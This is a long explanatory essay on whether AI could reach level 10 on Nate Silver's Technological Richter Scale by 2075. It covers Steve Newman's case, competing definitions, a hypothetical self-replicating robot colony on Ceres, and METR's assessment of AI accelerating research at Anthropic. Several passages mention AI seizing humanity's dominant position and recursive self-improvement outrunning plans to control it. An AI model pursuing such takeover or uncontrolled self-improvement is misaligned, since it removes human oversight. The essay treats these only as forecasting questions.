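# Could AI reach 10.0 on the Technological Richter Scale within fifty years? The arguments for and against

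## The Technological Richter Scale and what the claim says

The Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by how much they change the world. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, introduced it in *On the Edge* (2024). Electricity and the internet are at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is for a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet as well as its people.

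Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argues in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* that there is a strong case for AI reaching level 10 within fifty years, or by about 2075. He also argues in much of his blog that AI will bring less change in the next few years than its promoters expect. Some people find fifty years absurdly long, while others doubt that AI will ever reach a 10. Part of this disagreement is about AI, and part comes from the scale, because people mean different things by a 10.

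### How the scale works

Silver took two features from the earthquake scale that Charles Richter created in 1935. His scale is logarithmic, so each whole level represents ten times the effect of the level below. Higher levels are also rarer in the same proportion, so 6s occur about ten times as often as 7s. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reproduces Silver's description in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

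| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | One family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea on the record | A patent, a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
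| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another "technological singularity" |

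A singularity is a change in technology so fast and deep that past experience is a poor guide to life afterward. The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term.

If the scale is literally logarithmic, a 10 has a hundred times the effect of the internet and an 8.5 has about three times. The rarity rule roughly holds at the top of the scale too. Silver says the 9s could be counted on one or two hands. That means perhaps five or ten of them, from which the rule predicts between half a 10 and one 10 in all of history. Newman counts exactly one, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, though numbers this small are a weak test of the rule.

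The scale has no unit, and nobody has measured where technologies fall on it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but disputes some of the ratings. Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz would give the blockchain a low 6 at best, and he cites an estimate from the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, against a market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrency. A difference of one level is a factor of ten, and this disagreement is about products that already exist, so ratings of future technology can hardly be more precise.

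The line between 9 and 10 is also blurry because Silver's precedent for a 10 looks more like the sum of many inventions than a single one. The precedent is roughly the past twelve thousand years, when, as he describes it, humans became dominant and began to alter the shape of the Earth. Agriculture falls within that period and did much of the altering, but it gets only a 9.

### What Newman claims

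Newman's version of a 10 is a sum of this sort. It has three components, which he calls pillars:

- AI systems that can do pretty much anything people can do, as fast and as well, including work that takes judgment, taste and style.
- Robots that meet a similar standard, or nearly so, in physical tasks.
- Advances in materials science, manufacturing and related techniques that widen what people can do in the physical world while reducing their footprint on the environment.

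He calls the combination "Richter 10.0 AI" and ranks it above agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. It would begin a period he calls the Unrecognizable Age.

Newman sees "a strong case" for his central claim, that "we will create Richter 10.0 AI within 50 years", and he adds "conceivably much, much less". The essay dates from no earlier than November 24, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, because a footnote cites figures from that model. He also treats 2025 as the present when he looks back fifty years and then forward another fifty, so the deadline is about 2075.

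He gives no probability, and readers could take "a strong case" to mean 40% or 90%. Elsewhere in the essay he is more guarded, writing only that he would not be surprised if AI became more adaptable than human beings in a matter of decades, with the Unrecognizable Age fairly soon after. He also assumes that nothing will stop the process, such as a collective decision not to build advanced AI or a war that wrecks the supply of cutting-edge chips. He thinks the tipping point is near because of the long record of economic growth, the money now going into AI, and how far computers have come since 1975.

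### What counts as a 10

Silver defines a 10 by its effect on the world. It covers AI taking the dominant position from humans and any other form of singularity, whether or not people like the result. Newman defines a 10 by a list of technologies, the third of which has little to do with software. Under his definition, humans may stay in charge throughout. Mowshowitz's definition requires only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He counts its creation as at least a 10.0 even if humanity keeps control and gets the outcomes it hopes for, because making things smarter than ourselves "changes everything". He adds that one could call it an 11, since it would settle the fate of the universe as well as the Earth's.

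These readings would give some imagined worlds different ratings. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, keeps it firmly under control and uses it only to prove theorems. Mowshowitz would count this as a 10. Newman would not, because the robots and new materials would be missing, and by Silver's measure not much outside mathematics would have changed. Now suppose that AIs of merely human ability do the world's office work, robots as deft as people do its factory work, the factories make new materials in large quantities, and elected governments run everything as before. Newman would count this as a 10, but Silver might well call it a 9. If AIs instead seized control of the world using roughly today's machinery, that would be Silver's clearest case of a 10, but it would lack Newman's third component.

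So whether a forecast of "a 10 by 2075" comes true can depend on which writer's reading is used. Newman's is the relevant one for the fifty-year claim, but much of the evidence people cite in discussing that claim concerns superintelligence or takeover, and they need a further argument to connect that evidence to a 10 in Newman's sense.

### Three dates and several targets

Forecasters also attach their dates to different moments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, distinguishes three. The first is when a system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people work that capability into widely used products and routines. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics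 become large enough to measure. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Newman's word "create" suggests the first of these moments, whereas Silver's scale measures effects and so suggests the last. The gap between them could take up most of the fifty years. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. With a similar lag, AI would have to be in use by sometime between 2035 and 2055 to have transformed the world by 2075. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the lag will be as long, because software spreads almost instantly through the cloud and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption.

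The targets vary as much as the dates. Five terms recur in the literature.

The RAND study defines **artificial general intelligence (AGI)** as AI that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This second standard is demanding, but it leaves out Newman's robots because it covers only non-physical tasks.

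The best-known surveys of AI researchers use the term **high-level machine intelligence** for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a weaker definition, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

**Full automation of labor** is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey, the median dates for full automation and high-level machine intelligence were 69 years apart, although the two concepts sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by interpreting full automation to mean that machines must be deployed, but the survey's wording is about what machines could do.

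**Superintelligence**, Mowshowitz's threshold, goes beyond all of these.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined **transformative AI** in 2016 by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable threshold instead, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

Agriculture is a 9 on Silver's scale, so transformative AI means AI of about level 9 *or more*. A forecast of transformative AI could come true even if AI only matched the agricultural revolution and went no further. If each level really is a factor of ten, most of the distance to a 10 would then remain. A good argument for transformative AI by 2050 therefore needs another step to support a 10 by 2075.

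### Whether a 9 would stay a 9

Mowshowitz supplies that step by arguing that any substantial advance beyond what he calls GPT-5-level models would bring AI at least into the 9s. AI that good would probably be superintelligent, or able to help build something that was, and superintelligence is a 10. He finds it hard to imagine AI stuck at 9, because he doesn't see what would stop it from reaching a 10 soon afterward.

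The argument is strong if the 9 comes from AI that can do AI research, because such AI works on improving itself, which the printing press never did. It is weaker if the 9 comes from something else, such as cheap and reliable automation of ordinary office work, which might change society as much as agriculture did without producing new ideas about how to build better AI. The last step also depends on Mowshowitz's reading of a 10. Under Silver's or Newman's reading, superintelligence would count as a 10 only once it had affected the world, which in Newman's version requires factories.

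Mowshowitz also describes the opposite case, in which AI proves to be "only internet big". Models would stop improving at about GPT-5 level, and people would spend a long time getting the most out of them. He thought AI was already certain to reach 8.0 even without major improvements, and that falling costs and better tools would raise that to about 8.5. Only 45% of respondents to his Twitter poll agreed that models of that level would be at least as big as the internet.

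AI progress did not stop at GPT-5, so the technical half of this scenario has turned out wrong. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long human experts need for the software tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that figure was an hour and a half in April 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model raised it to just over three hours in May. The economic half of the scenario, in which much better models still amount to only an 8, remains possible.

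### Silver's chart and Silver's own odds

The scale measures how much change a technology causes, so a catastrophe can score as high as a golden age. A chart in Silver's book plots the levels AI might reach against how good or bad the result would be, from extraordinarily positive to disastrous. A line marks the level that AI has already passed. At level 10 the chart shows only very good or very bad outcomes, and Silver puts the odds at 50/50.

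Mowshowitz agrees that there is no middle outcome at 10 but thinks the odds of a good one are worse than even. He is more optimistic than Silver about lower levels, and would give better than 70% to an outcome at the chart's most positive edge if AI stopped in the 8s. He also suspects that many arguments about whether AI is dangerous are actually about what level it will reach. In his view, most people who expect things to turn out fine are expecting an 8, and he wishes they would say so.

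Silver has not committed to a level. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" on a fairly short timeline and another 25% that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI that matters more than the internet or the automobile, both 8s on his scale, but doesn't fundamentally reshape human dynamics across a broad range of fields. He did not say whether the first two outcomes would count as a 10. If they would, he gave even odds to something like Newman's claim, on a shorter timeline.

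By late 2026 Silver sounded more alarmed. Info Data's *Perché a Nate Silver l'AI sembra già troppo veloce* (2026), an article on the site of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, covers his essay "AI is moving way too fast", in which he calls AI coding tools miraculous and asks why he feels so unsettled. According to the article, his staff of four launched or updated four forecasting models between March and September. In a post on November 24, Silver (2026) quoted a passage from the essay in which he calls it "insane" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs are racing toward "recursive superintelligence" without a confident plan to control it. The phrase refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. He gave no new odds with these judgments about speed and danger.

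The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how AI would rate on the scale by 2040. In spring 2026, the experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, leaving 30% for level 7 or below. The institute compared level 10 to the rise of humans, much as Newman does. An 11% chance is high for an event with only one precedent, and the forecast covers less than a third of the time to 2075.

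### Four positions

Newman thinks a 10 will probably take decades and that five decades should be enough. Others think fifty years is far too long. Several leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within a few years, and anyone who agrees with them and accepts Mowshowitz's step from 9 to 10 will see 2075 as absurdly late.

Two groups on the other side can make similar forecasts for 2075. The first thinks AI may become very capable but will change the world only as fast as firms, institutions and habits can absorb it, a process economists call diffusion. People in this group can accept nearly all of Newman's claims about what AI will be able to do and still expect an 8 or a 9 in 2075. The second group thinks a 10 is improbable within fifty years, because today's methods lack something essential, because physical constraints will slow progress, or because money, energy or political consent will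 run out first.

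## The case for a level 10 within decades rather than years

Most predictions that everything is about to change have been wrong, as Newman concedes in his Second Thoughts essay. He thinks AI may be an exception because it could be approaching a threshold past which a small improvement has a very large effect.

### Thresholds and adaptability

Newman illustrates this with a virus. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten infections in all and the outbreak ends. If each infects 1.1 others, one case leads to more than a hundred new infections in the fiftieth round alone, and the numbers keep rising until the virus runs short of people to infect. Newman finds similar thresholds in history. *Homo sapiens* became important once people were intelligent enough to advance through culture rather than genetic change. Early farming had little impact until it could provide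 a tribe with more food than hunting and gathering.

The threshold he proposes for AI is adaptability. Every earlier invention suited only some uses, so a worker who lost a job to a machine could move to one that no machine could do. AI might eventually adapt to any task. Once it can learn new work faster than people can retrain, it will already be doing the jobs that displaced workers try to move into.

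The virus and farming examples only illustrate the idea, but the retraining point is an argument, because it gives a reason for the effect to jump when AI starts learning faster than people. That argument covers only jobs, though, and Newman's version of a 10 also requires capable robots and new materials. Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee rapid change. If each patient infects 1.1 others, the tenth round still has fewer than three new infections for each original case, and farming took thousands of years to spread after it became worthwhile.

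One reader of the essay doubted that AI is becoming more adaptable. The reader's father wanted to transcribe a large collection of handwritten documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced gibberish, and no amount of coaching would have helped. Google's later Gemini 3 did the job well enough to be useful. The reader argued that the old model never adapted, since a more capable one simply replaced it, and that this way of improving may work less well where data is scarce or unreliable, as in medicine.

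The best reply is that workers compete with the whole AI industry rather than with any single model. About eighteen months separated the two models, and nobody had to train Gemini 3 on this family's papers. Plenty of people take longer than that to change occupation. If each generation of models can do thousands of tasks that the last one could not, workers are in much the same position as if one model had learned them all. The reply works less well for knowledge that exists only inside a particular workplace, such as which supplier always delivers late. A new model won't come with that knowledge, so the AI has to learn it on the job. Newman agrees that today's AI is bad at this, which is one of his main reasons for predicting that a level 10 will take decades.

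He has also changed his account of where the threshold lies. In Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, he said the threshold lies in the whole system of models and the people who use them. He called ChatGPT's launch a turning point, although the models crossed no particular line that day. Their abilities had built up for some time, and then somebody packaged them in a way that caught on.

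The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, read back an older passage from Newman's blog that treats AI's impact as the product of eight factors, ranging from model training through app design to users' skill and adoption. If each factor improved by 25%, the product would grow about sixfold. But it would stay small as long as any one factor stayed near zero, as adoption does in a hospital that bans the software. This model is more realistic than a single threshold, but it is harder to forecast with. Newman said he could not guess what the next threshold would be.

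### Record spending

Newman next argues that the world has never had so much to spend on reaching the threshold. From a graph of world output over two thousand years, whose shape is disputed, he infers that the surplus after basic needs is larger than ever. Much of it goes into technology. By his figures, annual spending on AI is about 15 times that of the Apollo program at its peak and 25 times that of the Manhattan Project. He puts AI investment in 2025 at around $500 billion, and America's peak annual spending on the Second World War at about $1.15 trillion in today's money. He got both numbers by asking AI models. He also cites a McKinsey estimate of $5.2 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2030, which would mean spending more in some years than America did at its wartime peak.

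These comparisons are in dollars, and the American economy is far larger than it was in 1944. The war took nearly two-fifths of the country's output, while $1.15 trillion is about 4% of output today. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post from August 2025, Newman discussed a chart on which railroad investment in the 1880s peaked at three times the level of recent investment in telecommunications and AI data centers combined. The chart seems to show shares of the economy, and he warned that such startling figures often turn out to be wrong. Dollars probably matter more for his argument, because they buy the chips and pay the researchers. But if the chart is right, a much larger boom relative to the economy produced railroads, which nobody rates a 10.

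The reader with the handwritten documents objected that spending measures effort, not results. The results Newman cites were mostly tests and competitions, and although chess programs had taught people a lot about chess, it was unclear how much they had taught anyone about intelligence.

Newman argues only that the money makes the effort hard to stop, which is a more modest claim than this objection assumes. The methods behind Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, reached their limits several times, and each time the industry found new ones. He thinks AI now has similar momentum. Well-funded groups are already looking for methods that could take over if current ones stall. One of them, Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. A crash in AI stocks might do no more harm to AI than the dot-com crash did to the web. None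 of this guarantees success, but it makes a permanent halt at today's level less likely.

Some results since then have also gone beyond test scores. Anthropic's Mythos model found security flaws in real software and built working exploits for many of them, which impressed Newman. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the year's AI results in mathematics to an avalanche in the title of *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). A computer can check the answer in both fields, so the reader's objection still partly holds for work where no such check exists.

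### Computing at 25-year intervals

To show how far AI might go in fifty years, Newman looks back at the previous fifty and the quarter century before them.

| Year | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Vacuum tubes | No program could play a decent game of checkers |
| 1975 | Integrated circuits, which had recently replaced individual transistors | Rule-based systems showed some skill at medical diagnosis, but nobody put them to real use |
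| 2000 | General-purpose processors such as Intel's Pentium | Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and speech recognition was becoming practical |
| 2025 | Clusters of specialized chips that will soon need the output of whole nuclear plants | Models converse on any subject and surpass elite humans in math and coding contests |

He writes that anyone who compares 1975 with 2025 will find it hard to claim that the AI of science fiction won't become real in another fifty years.

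This kind of reasoning would have failed for aircraft. In 1919 the best planes were mostly wood and fabric. By 1969 people had walked on the Moon and Concorde had flown. Anyone making the same comparison in 1969 would have struggled to deny that ordinary passengers would travel in space by 2019, but in 2019 they flew at about the speed of a 1969 jet. Robotics has a closer example. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) likened the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computing power during the 1990s to make possible machines with the senses and movement of reptiles. Computers did get much faster, but no robot in 2000 could see or run like a lizard.

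AI has an advantage over aircraft because the human brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts. Nobody had similar proof that space travel could be cheap. AI designs also seem to have a lot of room for improvement. Newman estimates in *35 Thoughts* that the brain reflects hundreds of millions of design decisions that evolution has optimized, and he doubts that current AI models contain nearly as many.

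So the snapshots give decent support to the first of Newman's three pillars, AI that can do nearly anything people can, but little to the other two, robots and materials. His case for those two depends on a single sentence, the least developed step in the essay, where he writes that AI of this caliber should speed up progress in materials science, robotics and manufacturing.

### The Ceres scenario

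Newman accepts the usual reasons for expecting AI to change the world slowly. Regulation and fear of job losses will hold back its use, automating one job will move the bottleneck to another, and many of the world's problems come from politics and bad incentives more than from a shortage of intelligence. He thinks these obstacles will slow change "for a while", but his scenario describes one way around them.

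In 2055 a company or a country spends a trillion dollars to land 10,000 advanced robots on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, at $100 million each. The robots mine the rock and build factories, and each year they double their numbers and equipment. In 2065 fusion power and better materials cut the doubling time to six months. By 2075 ten trillion robots fill the asteroid. Its data centers house ten trillion digital minds working on science and technology, and a trillion of the robots work as their lab technicians.

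The arithmetic is right. Ten doublings multiply the original 10,000 robots by 1,024, which gives about 10 million in 2065. Twenty more doublings fit in the next ten years, which multiply that by about a million. But the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Robots in 2065 | Robots in 2075 | Year they reach ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, then six months (Newman) | 10 million | 10.7 trillion | 2075 |
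| One year throughout | 10 million | 10.5 billion | 2085 |
| Two years throughout | 320,000 | 10 million | 2115 |
| Three years throughout | 100,000 | 1 million | 2145 |

The speedup in 2065 alone accounts for a factor of a thousand. With a two-year doubling time, the asteroid colony would have about as many robots in 2075 as a large city has people, which would be remarkable but not a new epoch. Newman offers no evidence for any particular doubling time, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself from raw rock.

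Energy is another constraint. Ceres is about 2.8 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so sunlight there is about an eighth as strong, or 177 watts per square meter. The whole asteroid receives about 124 trillion watts. Divided among ten trillion robots, that is roughly 12 watts each, which would have to power the robot, its share of the factories and a digital mind. The scenario therefore requires the fusion power that Newman assumes, or enormous solar collectors in the space around Ceres, but only near the end. If each robot and its equipment used a kilowatt, sunlight on Ceres could support about 120 billion robots, a number the colony would not pass until around 2072.

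Fusion would create a heat problem. Nearly all the energy the robots used would end up as heat, and Ceres can lose heat only by radiating it into space. At a kilowatt per robot, the surface would settle at about 230°C unless the colony built radiators extending far beyond it. At 100 watts per robot, the surface would settle at around 10°C.

The colony would also have to make almost everything itself. If each robot needed just one gram of parts from Earth, the colony would need ten million tonnes of cargo, three-quarters of it in the last year. Advanced chips are the parts most likely to come from Earth, where making them takes a supply chain that spans many countries. Newman's remark that Ceres would by then be "noticeably depleted" implies very heavy industry. To use up even 1% of the asteroid, each robot would need about 900 tonnes of equipment and would have to build that much again every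 six months.

Newman says that the digital minds would exceed human research and development by a factor of a million. That implies about ten million human researchers, which is the right order of magnitude. But a million times as many researchers would not necessarily make a million times as many discoveries. Newman himself observes in *35 Thoughts* that Einstein worked when new data had raised questions nobody had yet answered, and that a million artificial geniuses could not all have such opportunities.

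Another reader noticed that the robots might not need human-level intelligence. They would have to copy themselves efficiently and correct their errors without human help, but they might manage both without being as adaptable as people. If so, the factories could be built before human-level AI.

The Ceres scenario cannot count as evidence that a 10 will arrive by 2075, because it assumes most of a 10 at the outset. It starts in 2055, after thirty years of AI-assisted progress in materials, with robots that can build an industrial economy out of rock. Those robots would already come close to meeting Newman's definition, and the rest of the scenario is about what they might do next. Newman presents it as something he threw together, and he expects the reality to be "more complicated and clever and stupid".

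The story does make a useful point about labor. In an ordinary economy, investors can build as many factories as they like, but the number of workers grows slowly, and each needs years of training. When robots build robots, factories can produce workers too, and software can copy a skill in seconds. Such an economy could also put most of its output into further growth, since it would not have to keep trillions of workers in comfort. The same reasoning applies outside Ceres, though nobody on the asteroid has a job to lose, which removes a motive for resistance.

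A colony on Ceres would do less to avoid regulation. Newman writes that permits and environmental reviews would not apply there, but the expedition has to leave from Earth, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. Most people would notice no difference until the colony's products reached Earth, and a new drug developed on Ceres would still need trials on human patients. By Newman's definition the colony could be a 10 without sending anything home, but by Silver's its products would first have to get past regulators on Earth. Newman also assumes that ten trillion minds would have no internal politics, and that nobody keeps advanced AI under tight control.

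### Why Newman says decades and not years

Newman likes Amara's law, the adage that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He doubts AI will transform the world in the next few years, mainly because he thinks it still lacks important abilities.

People can learn from far fewer examples than AI can. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, whereas Waymo's robot taxis had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. A commenter replied that the teenager has also had fifteen years of practice at seeing and moving. That is a fair point, but it doesn't account for a gap of that size.

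Another is learning on the job. Companies freeze a model after training it, so it does not keep what it learns from one piece of work for the next. A new employee soon learns where everything is and whom to ask, but current models, Newman writes, do everything "in their first hour on the job". They can keep notes in their context window, the text they take into account at one time, but he doubts that this will be enough for large projects.

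Long projects are also hard to teach. Developers train models by letting them attempt a task and adjusting them according to whether they succeed, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. That works when an attempt takes minutes, but a project that takes a month yields only one bit a month. Splitting the project into short pieces loses much of what makes it a project, because a programmer who finishes one piece understands the rest a little better, while a separate AI agent that does only that piece doesn't carry what it learned into the next.

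METR's measure of task length is some evidence against Newman's timetable. When he wrote, AI had even odds of completing tasks that take people about two hours, and that length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, ten more doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, a working year, by the middle of 2031. If the doubling time has shortened to four months, as Newman allows it may have, the date would be the end of 2028. His case for decades therefore has to rely on what the measure leaves out. He says that test tasks are self-contained and have answers that are simply right or wrong, whereas real work is connected to other work. For example, a program can give the correct output and still be hard for the next programmer to work on.

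Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) that the difference between clean and messy work is one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this difference by testing AI on simulated vending machines and by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

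By November 2025 Newman had found some evidence against his view that full automation of software engineering was years away. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes programmers who use AI to build tools that help them build better tools. One of them, the Chinese developer Liu Xiaopai, runs a dozen or more products mostly alone and reports over a million dollars a year in profit. Newman wrote that his confidence in his view was now "shaken, but not yet broken".

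He held on to it partly because these teams were working on small, new projects, while most programmers look after large, old ones. The teams also chose work that suited their tools, and some of them might have done very well with any tools. Instagram, for example, had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Even if the method spread, he expected the first effects to be limited, since Microsoft's engineers could work ten times faster without making Office ten times better. The exception would be AI laboratories, where faster work means better AI, and he said people should look there for a major impact.

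### How his view moved in 2026

In the spring 2026 interview, Newman still held that "the models are amazing, we're still far from AGI". By AGI he meant something with the full range of abilities of the most gifted people, such as the Google engineer Jeff Dean and the mathematician Terence Tao. He gave Mythos 300 points for its success at finding security flaws and put full human ability at 50,000. But he added that "far" "might only be like five years now".

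The two statements are compatible if progress is exponential. The scores were a figure of speech, but going from 300 to 50,000 takes between seven and eight doublings, which would take a little over four years if the score doubled every seven months.

He was also less sure of himself. He found it hard to name good examples of what AI still could not do, and said this made him worry that he was wrong. Three questions seemed open to him:

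- What does improving an AI model actually take? If it is mostly coding and designing experiments, AI might automate the work within a year. It may also call for judgment that only people with years of experience have, and outsiders cannot easily tell.
- Would AI that is superhuman at coding and math quickly become superhuman at teaching, managing and business strategy? Newman wondered whether some "AI as normal technology" factor would get in the way. He was referring to the slow-diffusion view, which *Lab vs. Life* on his blog contrasts with forecasts of sudden superintelligence.
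- Do robots have another thirty years to go? Self-driving cars took decades, and driving is fairly simple. A car can only speed up, slow down and turn, which Newman compared to the movements of one finger, and it can always pull over and stop. On the other hand, superintelligent AI might solve the remaining problems of robotics quickly. He could not rule that out, but thought nobody had demonstrated it.

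These doubts affect his estimate of "decades" much more than his fifty-year claim. If AGI arrived in 2031, more than forty years would remain to develop robots and materials. Even if robotics took thirty more years of work, that work would end in the 2050s, about when the expedition leaves for Ceres.

The people around Newman moved further than he did. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes The Curve, the conference that Newman's institute holds in Berkeley. Most of the people Pariser spoke to there in October seemed to accept that AI could be running AI development by the end of 2027. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave perhaps five to ten years for a minimal form of superintelligence and said it would need no extraordinary breakthroughs. Newman gave no date in his opening remarks, but said it was becoming impossible for any one person to make sense of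 developments.

Patel had been closer to Newman's position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful as a result, and he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, because he had changed his answer to the first of Newman's three questions. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and would then make a great deal of progress in a single year.

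## The case that fifty years is much too long

Most people who find fifty years absurdly long expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI, and decades of progress to then fit into a few years. In November 2026, an outside assessment of Anthropic provided the best evidence so far for this view, and several well-known forecasters moved their dates to 2027.

### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic writes that AI has not reached this point and may never do so. But a weaker loop is already running, in which researchers use models to write code and run experiments, produce a better model from that work, and use the new model for the next round.

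Such a loop doesn't have to speed up. Better AI adds to research effort, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates only if each gain in AI ability adds more than enough research effort to offset the increased difficulty of the next gain.

Economists usually put this in a formula:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

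Here A is the quality of AI software (how much ability it gets from a given amount of computing power), R is research effort, and c is a constant. If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles R, because the same chips can do twice as much work. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves only if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

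Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. Each doubling then doubles the research done per month, so how long the next doubling takes depends on how much more research it requires than the last.

| r | Cost of each doubling compared with the last | How long successive doublings take | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 2.8 years |
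| 1 | 2 times | 12 months each | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years | 31 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years, so some factor it leaves out would have to stop the process. With r at 0.5, the sixth doubling alone would take 32 years and end well after 2075.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI research. AI research also needs chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but two versions of its model gave conflicting answers.

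### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If the loop is speeding up, the first signs should appear inside the leading laboratories. METR looked for them at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

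METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

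The number depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old pace, could explain the results from public models alone. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

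METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The 80% matters more than the 1.9, because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline begins just before that, so the new doubling is in addition to that earlier acceleration. But another new training method could have caused the new doubling.

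METR thinks otherwise, but readers can't check the most important step in its reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its judgment still deserves some weight, since few outsiders have seen as much of a laboratory's internal data.

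Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where the speedup is plausibly due to AI. In August the company wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

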